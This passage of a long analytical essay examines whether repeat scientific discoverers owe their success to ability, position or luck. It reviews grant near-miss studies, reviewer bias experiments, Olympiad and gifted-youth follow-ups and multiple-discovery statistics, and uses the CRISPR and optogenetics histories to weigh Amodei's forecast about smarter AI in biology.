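The calculation changes if many people leave both groups. Suppose 30% of the winners leave for reasons unrelated to their work, and 42% of the losers leave, mostly those whose papers are doing badly. The remaining losers would then have a hit rate of 16.1% if those who left had a rate of 9.4%, which is plausible. Removing the weakest winners does not correct for this, because the two groups lose different kinds of people.

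Traag and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*. Among people who applied again, earlier losers had more citations than earlier winners in the years between the two applications. There was no difference among all applicants, and the gap between reapplicants also disappeared over ten years. In a comment published with the paper, a reviewer noted that the gap seems to come from only one of the six funders, in Austria. Most likely, narrowly losing a grant neither improves nor damages the work of the people who stay.

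#### Newer designs

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 applicants to Britain's Medical Research Council, half of them successful. They weighted the two groups to match on age, earlier funding, publications and other recorded traits. Winners later brought in much more research income but did not publish more or, overall, get more citations, though among women, winners were cited more. Interviews with award holders suggest that protected time may have helped, since 14 of the 24 women took maternity leave during their award.

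Weighting corrects only for recorded differences, so this evidence is weaker than a near-miss comparison. Stavropoulou and Viney also left out 45 losers who had won a similar award from another funder. These were probably among the strongest losers, so excluding them would make winning look more valuable than it was, both for income and for the women's citations.

*Science Utopia?* (2026) reports a near-miss comparison in a simulated research community, where 500 language-model agents competed for grants over six years. Narrow winners gained no detectable advantage in funding over the next three years, but the margin of error was wide, and a simulation is weak evidence about real scientists. The comparison also followed only agents that kept competing, so it could not detect the main effect in the six-funder study, which was that losers stop applying.

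### Reviewers who see a famous name

Fame can also determine whether a paper gets published. Merton retold a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name went missing from a paper he submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it once they learned who had written it.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on this advantage. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a young former student of his, had written a paper together. The researchers asked 3,300 people to review it for a finance journal, naming only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. According to the summary in *Pandora's Box*, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua and 30.7% when it named nobody. Because people who agree to review a laureate's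 paper may already admire him, the researchers then took reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave them one of the three versions.

All the reviewers judged the same paper, but 23% recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw Inoua's. The laureate was therefore 2.2 times as likely as the novice to avoid a rejection. This is by far the largest effect of reputation on judgement in any of these experiments, and the only one measured by assigning names to reviewers purely at random.

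It concerns one paper in one field, though, and a recommendation to reject is only a step towards a decision. The novice could send the paper to another journal. The lasting harm would be publication in a less prestigious journal and perhaps half the citations, judging by the identical papers that appeared in two journals. It is also unclear how much of the 2.2 applies to major discoveries. A method that works will spread once other laboratories have tried it, whatever the first reviewers thought, but the delay may be long enough for somebody else to get the credit.

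Ordinary reviewing shows a similar pattern. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences, covering 21,535 articles. People who had not published at a conference before were under-represented where reviewers could see the authors' names. The conferences chose their own reviewing rules, so other differences between them may have contributed.

### The same songs in parallel markets

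No one can rerun the history of science to see whether the same people would come out on top. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did something similar with pop songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, 14,341 people could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some visitors saw only the songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one, and the researchers divided these people among parallel markets that began with the same songs and developed separately.

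Showing the download counts made success more unequal, because popular songs became even more popular. It also made success less predictable, since a song could do well in one market and poorly in another. Both effects grew when the researchers made the influence stronger. Quality still mattered, because songs that people liked when they chose independently rarely did badly.

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the researchers inverted the popularity ranking so that visitors saw the least popular songs at the top. For most songs the false ranking became true over time, though some songs recovered. If science worked like this, able scientists would seldom fail completely, and luck would determine which of them became stars.

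The comparison with science is weakest for the discoveries that matter here. A song's quality is just how much people like it, so changing what people like changes the outcome, whereas a gene-editing tool either cuts DNA in the right place or doesn't, whatever people think of it. The experiment is a better model of how a field chooses among several sound ideas. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports a simulation suggesting that copying what seems to work can do harm even there. The simulated scientists preferred theories that fitted the available data well, regardless of who had proposed them. They discarded bad theories quickly but explored a narrower range and missed better ones. When they tuned their copying to make their theories look as successful as possible, the inequality among them resembled that in real science, but their theories got worse.

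### How much of the lasting factor could be position

Among physicists, the lasting factor $Q$ had a variance of 0.21 in the logarithm of citations. Suppose a share $f$ of scientists hold a favoured position that multiplies the citations of all their papers by $m$. This alone contributes a variance of

$$f(1-f)(\ln m)^2.$$

The best measured value of $m$ is the 35% boost from a Howard Hughes appointment, which gives $\ln m = 0.30$. Applying that boost permanently to every paper overstates the advantage, since older papers gained almost nothing. But the appointment only made prominent scientists slightly more prominent, and going from unknown to known may bring a larger boost. Grants add nothing to this calculation, because scientists who narrowly won them did not get more citations overall than those who narrowly missed out.

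None of the experiments measures the effect of a whole career at a leading department. Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations*, found that in six fields authors at the world's top 100 institutions receive a disproportionate share of citations, but they did not control for the quality of the work. The last row of the table therefore rests on a guess that a quarter of scientists are in departments that raise their citations by another 50%, and that these scientists all get the 35% boost as well. The right-hand column repeats the earlier one-in-740 comparison between the median physicist and a physicist two standard deviations better, counting only the part of $Q$ that is not due to position.

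| Assumption about position | Share of the variance in $Q$ | How much more often the better physicist gets the hit |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0% | 15 times |
| A tenth of scientists get a 35% boost | 4% | 14 times |
| Half of scientists get a 35% boost | 11% | 13 times |
| As above, and half of those get a further 50% from their department | 40% | 9 times |

The experiments alone support a figure of about a tenth, and reaching 40% requires adding an unmeasured effect of departments. For the figure to reach half, a scientist one standard deviation better placed than average would have to get 38% more citations on every paper, which is more than a Howard Hughes appointment brought to even the newest papers. An advantage that large is possible if the benefits of a good adviser, a rich laboratory and a famous name add up over decades.

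Any division of the variance between skill and position is approximate, for two reasons. Able people tend to get good positions, so some of the variance can't be assigned to either factor alone. A good position can also build skill. Of 55 American laureates in Merton's figures, 34 had worked as young scientists under other laureates, and many told Zuckerman that they had learned there to recognise an important problem. This ability counts as skill because scientists take it with them to their next job, even though only a few had the chance to learn it in a great laboratory.

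Citations are a poor guide to the rarest discoveries, but the grant studies allow a separate check on those. Suppose that making a major discovery requires a mid-career grant, so that a lucky early win multiplies a scientist's chance by $r = 2.6$, as in the Netherlands. For two groups whose chances differ by a factor $r$, the multiplier $1+\text{CV}^2$ on the expected number of repeat discoverers can be at most

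$$\frac{(1+r)^2}{4r},$$

whatever the share of lucky people. For $r = 2.6$ it is 1.25. Explaining four double Nobel laureates in a pool of 100,000 takes a multiplier of about 6, which would need some eight independent strokes of luck of this size, each multiplying the effect of the others. With the ratio near the line in the six-funder study, 20% to 18%, the multiplier is barely above 1.

The early advantage of a grant is therefore too small to produce the double laureates unless it compounds many times over. This calculation fails if a few scientists have a much larger advantage than a young grant winner gets, such as the only working instrument of its kind. The near-miss studies can't rule this out, because they all follow ordinary applicants close to a funding cutoff, and a scientist with a Nobel Prize is far above it. If Amodei is right that many of the great projects were scrappy and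 had little money, then money is a less likely explanation for the people he has in mind.

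## Checking whether the lasting factor is intelligence

Position probably explains only a minority of the differences in $Q$, so most of the lasting personal factor is likely to be skill. That skill need not be intelligence. A physicist may keep writing well-cited papers because she reasons better than her colleagues, or because she knows more, works longer hours or attracts better students. She may also have better *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Amodei's forecast depends on which of these explains the lasting factor.

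Publication records can't show whether the lasting factor is intelligence, because a fast thinker and a tireless one can have the same $Q$. Researchers need a measure of ability from before the career began, so they give young people a hard test and compare the output of high and low scorers decades later. Fame and a well-funded laboratory can't have raised a score at 13 or 18. Good teaching could have, so a link between scores and discoveries doesn't prove that inborn ability was the cause. But to make a forecast about AI, we only need to know whether people with more problem-solving ability discover more, not where that ability comes from.

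### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students under 20. Each country enters up to six contestants, who attempt six problems worth seven points each over two days. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, using databases of mathematics doctorates and publications up to 2015.

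The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Among contestants from the same country, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Someone one standard deviation above the average was therefore about 50% more likely to earn a doctorate (33% instead of 22%) and published about a third more. A point on the two hardest problems was 1.5 times as predictive of a doctorate as a point on the other four, and about three times as predictive of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

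The gap widens at the top, as it does in the Q-model. Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate published more than other graduates of the ten best mathematics departments, and were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal. That ratio is uncertain, because fewer than a dozen of the 4,710 contestants won one. The Fields Medal also goes only to people aged 40 or under, which favours those who start early.

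Doing well at the Olympiad might itself launch a career, in which case the scores would predict success even if ability didn't matter. Agarwal and Gaule checked this by comparing contestants just above and just below the cutoff for a medal or a better medal. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, give or take five, and had no visible effect on publications. So the medal itself probably does little, although places at good universities and years of training could still help high scorers.

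Contestants' scores leave most of the variation in their later careers unexplained, and many talented contestants went on to do something other than research. Score, country and year together account for about 14% of the variance in log publications, and score alone accounts for about 8% of the variance in who earns a doctorate.

### Differences within the top 1%

According to the *threshold hypothesis*, intelligence helps up to a certain level, often put at an IQ of about 120, and makes no difference beyond it. About one person in eleven has an IQ above 120, and most scientists are probably among them. If the hypothesis is right, differences in intelligence can't explain why some scientists discover more than others.

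The hypothesis owes much to the psychologist Lewis Terman, who began following about 1,500 Californian children with high IQs in the 1920s. According to Nature (2016), few became esteemed scientists, and Terman's tests had excluded William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both won Nobel Prizes in physics. But Terman's sample was far too small to test the hypothesis. If one American in a million in that generation won a science Nobel, and a high IQ made winning a hundred times more likely, he could have expected 0.15 laureates in his sample.

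The psychologist Julian Stanley thought Terman had missed the two physicists because he had no good test of mathematical reasoning. In 1971 Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 people. Most of them took the SAT, an American university entrance exam for 17-year-olds, by the age of 13, because they would all have scored nearly full marks on an easier test. On the SAT's mathematics section, which is scored up to 800, a 13-year-old needed 500 to be in the top 1 in 200 and 700 to be in the top 1 in 10,000.

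In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their scores at 13. Over 25 years later, people in the top quarter were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent or a very high income. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes another analysis, in which 18 of 2,409 participants held tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at one of the top 50 American universities. Their average mathematics score at 13 was 697, almost exactly the cutoff for the top 1 in 10,000.

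High scorers might have done better only because their scores got them into longer and better courses. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested this on 1,586 participants by comparing people with the same level of degree. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates, the share with a patent or a scientific publication rose with the mathematics score at age 13.

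So the threshold hypothesis fails, at least up to the level these tests can measure. The gains are smaller for ordinary academic success than for prizes. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* followed 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematics for about four decades, and 4.1% of them had tenure at a major research university. Among 579 people in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal ability, drawn from Stanley's study and a similar one at Duke University, about 6% had tenure. Their scores were a hundred times rarer, but they were only about one and a half times as likely to have tenure. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, since the 579 were younger when the researchers checked and many of them had mainly verbal gifts.

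### Why ability seems to matter less among scientists

Studies of working scientists often find that ability hardly predicts success. They compare people whom universities have already selected for ability, which shrinks the differences between them. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If ability and output have a correlation of $\rho$ in the whole population, and the spread of ability in the selected group is a fraction $u$ of the spread in the population, then the correlation in the selected group is

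$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}.$$

If ability follows a bell curve, its standard deviation among the top 1% of people is 0.31 times that in the whole population. A correlation of 0.5 between ability and output therefore falls to 0.18 in this group, and the share of the variance in output that ability explains falls from 25% to 3%. An extra point of ability still raises expected output by the same amount. Forecasts about smarter AI depend on that amount, so a low correlation among professors is a poor reason to expect little from extra ability.

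Real selection is worse than this, because universities choose people for several qualities at once. Suppose that output is the sum of ability, drive and luck, that ability and drive are independent and vary equally, and that universities hire the 1% of people with the highest sum of ability and drive. Anyone hired with only moderate ability must have exceptional drive. Among the people hired, an extra unit of ability goes with less than a fifth of a unit of extra output, although its true effect is a whole unit. Ability would seem almost useless, even though it affects output as much as drive does.

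Scientists are heavily selected for ability. Agarwal and Gaule mention reports that physicists with doctorates have an average IQ of around 140, a level about one person in 250 reaches. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest*, studied 714 graduate students whom Stanley's project had surveyed in 1992, when they were in their first or second year at leading American science departments. Those who became leaders in their fields over the next 25 years differed from the others in interests, values and personality, and they worked longer hours. Drive clearly matters, but this study was more likely to detect its effect than that of ability, because all the students had already passed the same demanding admissions process.

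Range restriction also affects the Olympiad study, since every contestant had qualified through national competitions. A single exam is an imprecise measure of ability, which weakens the measured link further. The 8% and 14% figures therefore understate how much mathematical ability matters among people in general.

### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known sceptical argument in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design and becomes exponentially smarter. Chollet argued that if brainpower limited people's achievements, those with extraordinary IQs would achieve extraordinary things, but most of them lead ordinary lives. He accepted that a higher IQ helps up to a point, but saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 was more likely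 to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the summary that the bottleneck is "our environment, not our brain".

He is right that most people with exceptional scores achieve nothing exceptional. In *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), the most successful group is gold medallists at the mathematical Olympiad, and only one in 56 of them has won a major scientific prize. Among undergraduates from ten of the world's leading universities, the figure is about one in 4,000. Because the prizes are so rare, the medallists can be about 70 times as likely to win one even though 98% of them have not.

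Chollet's claim about IQs of 130 and 170 is the threshold hypothesis with a slightly higher threshold. An IQ of 130 is roughly the top 2%, and Lubinski and Benbow estimate that nearly everyone in the top 1 in 10,000 scores 160 or above. Within that range, higher scorers earn more doctorates and patents, publish more, and hold more research posts. Chollet's claim could still be true of the greatest discoveries, which are too rare for Stanley's study to measure, but the Olympiad results suggest that ability matters more as achievements get rarer.

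### Equal scores, unequal careers

Chollet's point about the environment has better support. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants with the same Olympiad score from richer and poorer countries. Those from low-income countries produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations. The paper reports these gaps as 34% and 56%, but those figures are differences in logarithms. Growing up in a poor country reduced a contestant's output as much as scoring 12 points lower, which is more than a standard deviation.

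Most of that gap comes from differences in who becomes a mathematician. About 26% of the contestants from high-income countries earned mathematics doctorates, and the regression implies about 11% for equally strong contestants from low-income countries. If only people with doctorates published, and all of them published equally, this difference alone would produce nine-tenths of the gap in publications. Contestants from low-income countries who became mathematicians seem to have done nearly as well as those from high-income countries. The environment in this case mostly affected whether people used their ability for mathematics, a problem an AI system would not have.

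Circumstances also affect who gets high scores. Calaway found that mathematics teachers who organise clubs and competitions cause exceptional students to win honours and go into science and technology careers, and that many exceptional students have no mentor. Bell and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and Gaule, found that American children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes. The repeat discoverers of the past century therefore came from a small part of the world's talent.

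Workplaces matter too. Way, Morgan, Larremore and Clauset (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, studied 2,453 early-career professors in all 205 American and Canadian computer science departments that award doctorates. They matched people who had trained at similarly prestigious universities but worked in departments of different prestige, and people with similar jobs who had trained at different places. The prestige of someone's current department predicted both how many papers they wrote and how often they were cited, while the prestige of where they had trained predicted only citations.

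Matching can't rule out that prestigious departments hire people with more promise than their records show. The four researchers looked for signs that such departments select or retain more productive people, and found that selection and retention explained less than the environment did. Zhang, Wapman, Larremore and Clauset (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, then identified a likely mechanism for the environment's effect. Among 78,802 professors at 262 American universities, those at prestigious institutions had larger research groups because more funded students and postdocs were available. They published hardly any more papers without group members than professors elsewhere did. Their advantage was mainly in fields where professors usually publish with their groups.

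These results explain the number of attempts better than the success of each one. A professor with twenty students can write many more papers without a higher $Q$, and so has more chances of a major discovery. Some repeat discoverers in laboratory science may therefore owe their success more to the size of their groups than to their intelligence. Their success would then be evidence for the benefits of having more researchers rather than smarter ones.

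### Where ability predicts discovery

Mathematics needs little equipment and few assistants, so ability should matter more there than in laboratory science. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang tested several fields by matching medallists from five international school Olympiads to the winners of 126 major scientific awards between 2010 and 2023.

| Olympiad | Prizes won by former contestants | Medallists' chance of a major prize, compared with undergraduates from ten leading universities | Top 100 contestants of 2000 who earned a doctorate |
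|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 88 | about 30 times | 65% |
| Informatics (programming) | 10 | about 10 times | 46% |
| Physics | 9 | two to three times, barely distinguishable from equal | 66% |
| Chemistry | 1 | no detectable advantage | 66% |
| Biology | 0 | no detectable advantage | 48% |

The chemistry medallists became scientists as often as the mathematics medallists, but almost none of them won a major prize. Ability might matter less in chemistry, where results depend more on equipment, staff and luck, but Agarwal and colleagues doubt this because former contestants in the mathematical Olympiad also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than the physics or informatics contestants won in all fields. If we exclude the mathematics medallists' prizes in mathematics and reduce their prize rate in proportion, they still win prizes almost four times as often as the university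 graduates. Mathematical reasoning therefore seems to help in other fields, though most of the 11 prizes may have been in related fields such as computer science.

The Olympiads may also differ in how well they measure ability. The mathematical Olympiad is the oldest, and it draws on the largest pool of students because it needs only pen and paper. Half of the marks in the biology Olympiad come from about a hundred theory questions, which probably reward knowledge more than reasoning. The biology Olympiad also began only in 1990, so its oldest medallists were around 50 when the prize data ended, and many biologists win their major prizes later than that. The medallists' age can't explain the result for chemistry, whose Olympiad dates from 1968.

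Testing the reasoning of a whole population avoids some of these problems. Agarwal and colleagues cite Aghion and colleagues, who compared Finnish men's scores on the intelligence test they take on entering the army with their later patents. Scoring in the top tenth raised the chance of becoming an inventor by two to three percentage points, against an average chance of 1%. This is a large advantage, but patents are much more common than major discoveries and come from every branch of technology.

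In Stanley's study, 563 people had also taken tests of spatial ability, and 35 of them had published in biology or medicine by the age of 48. The published analysis covers which fields people succeeded in, not how much they discovered. The evidence that higher ability leads to more major discoveries is strong in mathematics, fairly good in computing and weak in physics. For biology, the subject of Amodei's forecast, nobody has yet measured the ability of a large group of future biologists and counted their later major discoveries.

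## Checking whether the discoveries would have come anyway

Even a repeat discoverer who owes her success entirely to intelligence may have changed science very little, because somebody else might have made the same discoveries soon afterwards. If she finds a result in year 0 and a rival would have found it in year 2, she brought it forward by two years. Prizes and citations do not measure this gap, since she would get the same credit whether the rival was a month or fifty years behind.

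A chemist who is slightly quicker than several good rivals might finish a month ahead of them on ten important problems. She would have one of the best records in the history of chemistry, but without her each discovery would have come only a month later. A colleague who made one discovery that nobody else would have made for twenty years would look far less impressive, although his absence would have delayed chemistry more.

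### Discoveries with several discoverers

A *multiple discovery*, or multiple, is one that two or more people make independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 of them, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers went to the US Patent Office on the same day). They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. But the economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made.

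In 1961 Robert Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones with a single discoverer need explaining. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, one of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished that other people later rediscovered. Merton also argued, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, that scientists' worry about priority makes sense only if they have rivals. On this view, a discovery usually looks unique because the rivals stopped work when they heard about it.

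Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described a genius as the equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists, who between them would eventually have made all of the genius's discoveries. Suppose one woman makes ten discoveries, and ten other people would each have made one of them a few years later. Her record contains 45 same-person pairs. Without her there would be no pairs, but science would still have all ten discoveries. A scientist can therefore be highly skilled and make repeated discoveries even if all of them were inevitable. It also follows that enough ordinary scientists can replace a genius, although in this example her skill brings each discovery forward by a few years and frees ten people to work on something else.

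Merton's evidence that geniuses took part in a great many multiples is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who makes many discoveries will share more of them with somebody else by chance. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, which Clancy describes, partly addresses this problem by allowing for how many papers each scientist had written. Scientists with more citations were still more likely to say that somebody had beaten them to a result, so highly cited scientists seem to work where there are more rivals.

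Merton also attached a condition to the claim that discoveries are inevitable. Historians know who made a discovery but rarely how many people tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists of what ability it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that a funder who pays only one team per problem to avoid duplication might get no solution.

### What the Poisson curve can show

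Simonton, who proposed the equal-odds rule, thought that chance explained multiples better than inevitability did. In studies that he summarises in *Abstracts 1-199*, he counted how many multiples had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts closely followed a Poisson distribution, in which the chance that exactly $n$ people make a given discovery is

$$P(n) = \frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!},$$

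where $\lambda$ is the average number of discoverers. If a hundred scientists each have a 1% chance of making a certain discovery, $\lambda$ is 1. Nobody makes the discovery 37% of the time, one person makes it 37% of the time, and two or more people make it 26% of the time. Simonton's estimates were close to this. He put the chance that nobody makes a possible discovery at over a third, which is a long way from inevitable.

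The good Poisson fit does not by itself count against Merton, because whether discoveries are inevitable depends on the value of $\lambda$, not on the shape of the curve. If three hundred scientists each have a 1% chance of making a discovery, $\lambda$ is 3 and the counts still follow a Poisson curve, but there is only a 5% chance that none of them makes it.

$\lambda$ is hard to estimate because the lists contain only multiples. One clue is the ratio of discoveries with three discoverers to discoveries with two, which is $\lambda/3$ on a Poisson curve. Simonton thought that the lists miss many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If half of the pairs are missing, an apparent $\lambda$ of 1 is really 0.5, and the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes rises from 37% to 61%. An error in the other direction is also likely, because rivals give up once a result is published,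 so the record contains fewer discoverers than would eventually have appeared.

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a different curve, in which news of one discovery lowers the chance of another. Simonton replied that, with the available data, their curve was almost the same as a Poisson curve. He also simulated six versions of the process, some of which let scientists hear about each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same pattern of multiples, but they differed in how many discoveries nobody made, so we can't tell from the pattern how much science would lose without a particular person.

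Li, Lin and Wu (2025) dispute the fit itself in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They found that a few discoveries have far more discoverers than a Poisson curve predicts, both in Merton's and Simonton's own lists and in two newer datasets. Such a long tail would appear if discoveries differ in how many people are looking for them, just as accident counts have a long tail when people differ in how prone they are to accidents. In that case, a single $\lambda$ describes the data poorly, because some discoveries have many seekers and others have almost none.

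One of the newer datasets is open to doubt. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 influential papers with a high *disruption index*, meaning that later papers tend to cite them without citing the work they built on. They counted two such papers as a multiple if both displaced the same older paper. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both reworked a 1931 result by Kurt Gödel, are a convincing example. The double helix is less convincing, because James Watson and Francis Crick had seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray results and so did not work independently of her. According to *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), citation patterns can't identify breakthroughs at all. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that the index can also miss real multiples if one of the discoverers cites the other.

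### From ties to lead times

Structural biology gives a cleaner count of simultaneous discoveries. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein deposit it in a shared database, usually in confidence, before they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished the same protein without knowing about each other. Clancy reports that this happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In the 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists said that someone had already beaten them on their current project. If they were on average halfway through, that implies about a 2.5% chance of being beaten on each project.

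The frequency of ties can be turned into an estimate of how long a replacement would take. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on a computer science blog, treats rival discoverers as arriving at random at a steady rate. If they arrive at a rate of $r$ a year and news of the first result takes $u$ years to spread, the chance of a tie is

$$1 - e^{-ru},$$

and the average wait for the next discoverer is $1/r$ years. Rare ties therefore imply long waits, and the average wait is how far the first discoverer brought the result forward. The table assumes that news takes one year to spread.

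| Chance of a tie within the year | Average wait for a replacement | Chance that nobody finds the result within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, about the rate for proteins | 33 years | 54% |
| 10%, Clancy's guess for important ideas | 9.5 years | 12% |
| 39% | 2 years | less than 1 in 20,000 |

By these figures, most ordinary papers would have no replacement for decades. Patents give an even lower rate of duplication. US disputes over who invented something first led to 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, or 0.02% of applications. Taken literally, that rate would mean waiting thousands of years for a duplicate, but most people who duplicate an invention probably never reach a formal dispute.

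Important results attract more competitors. Proteins that two teams solved independently received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for those that only one team solved. Hill and Stein also predicted each protein's citations from facts available before anyone started work, and found many more groups working on the promising ones. Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge would survive the loss of almost any scientist, but its minor offshoots would not. He thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them.

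The assumption that discoveries arrive at a steady rate is rough. Better tools make a missed discovery easier to find later, but fields also move on and forget old questions. Simonton adds in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (2018) that near-simultaneous discoveries partly reflect how fast news travels. The average gap between the first and last discoverers in a multiple (a discovery made independently by two or more people) fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two in the twentieth. In one study, the gap was ten years or longer for more than a third of multiples.

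Long periods of isolation test this more directly. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the topics on the two sides drifted further apart each year. In the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians also developed different specialities. Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. So a large and very able community can miss useful results for decades. Clancy notes, however, that the arrival of Soviet ideas did not obviously transform American mathematics, perhaps because the most important results had already crossed the border or appeared on both sides.

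### When a star dies

Researchers can study early deaths to see what happens to a field when it loses a leading scientist. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower, so other people did not fully replace what the collaborators had lost. By that measure, a star with twenty regular collaborators adds as much as one or one and a half of them would produce, on top of her own papers.

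*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the narrow subfields in which eminent life scientists had worked before dying prematurely. The working-paper version covers 452 of these scientists. After their deaths, their collaborators published much less in those subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders hesitate to challenge a leader who is still alive, which would be a drawback of the Matthew effect.

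Whether a subfield gains overall depends on the share of its papers the collaborators had been writing. If they wrote a tenth, an 8.6% rise among everyone else makes up for a fall of up to 77% in the collaborators' output. If they wrote a fifth, the same rise makes up for a fall of only up to 34%.

The newcomers did not make the star's missing discoveries, because they drew on different earlier work and took the subfields in new directions. The studies therefore show that a field can replace a star's output, but not that it would have made the same discoveries. They are also poor evidence against returns to skill, because a star whose position discourages competitors may still be excellent at research. Since a scientist's best paper can come late, early deaths probably deprived some of these fields of major discoveries that nobody can now identify.

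### The long wait for CRISPR

Amodei's second reason for expecting high returns to intelligence is that major discoveries often "could have been made" years earlier. If nobody notices for decades that a discovery is possible, better researchers would have made it decades sooner. He gives the example of CRISPR, writing that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

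The history supports a much shorter delay. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino's group in Osaka noticed odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium but didn't know what the sequences did. In 2005 Francisco Mojica's group and two others reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested an immune system. Researchers at the food company Danisco confirmed this by experiment in 2007. A year later Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the system attacks DNA, and pointed out that it might therefore be a useful tool. In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier's group found a second RNA molecule that the cutting enzyme Cas9 needs, and in June 2012 she and Jennifer Doudna published a way to aim the enzyme at any chosen sequence.

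So biologists had known about the repeats since the 1980s, but not that they were part of an immune system. They recognised the possible use about a year after confirming what the system did, and Doudna and Charpentier made it work about a year after the last missing part was found. Most of the 25 years was spent finding out what the repeats were. That might have gone faster with more people on the problem, and Mojica spent more than a year trying to publish his finding, which fits Amodei's complaint that promising directions lack support. But Mojica could match the repeats to viruses only after other people had sequenced enough viruses.

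Several groups also reached almost every stage of the CRISPR discovery at about the same time. Three groups found in the same year that CRISPR sequences match viral DNA. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius published a demonstration of programmable cutting three months after Doudna and Charpentier, though it had submitted its paper to a journal before they submitted theirs. In January 2013, two groups, led by Feng Zhang and George Church, published edits to human cells on the same day. If any group clever enough could have discovered CRISPR editing at any time over 25 years, and the chance of a rival doing so was a steady 4% a year, the chance of a second group succeeding within three months would be about 1%. The closeness of the results suggests that the discovery became possible shortly before several groups made it. Without Doudna and Charpentier, gene editing with CRISPR would probably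 have arrived within a year.

Optogenetics, also on Amodei's list, ended similarly. Pan and Boyden each put the light-sensitive channel into neurons within about a year of its publication in 2003. The value of controlling neurons or editing genes was obvious in advance, so a new way of doing either drew competitors as soon as the parts existed. Clancy's account predicts that several groups will make discoveries like these at about the same time, but that there will be long delays for steps such as working out what unexplained DNA repeats in bacteria are for.

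A long lead over other discoverers can also be worth very little. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, but almost nobody used his results until three botanists rediscovered the laws within weeks of one another in 1900. Similarly, some of the delay that Amodei attributes to a shortage of talent may come from a shortage of attention. He mentions the early work on mRNA vaccines, which lacked support even though the idea existed.

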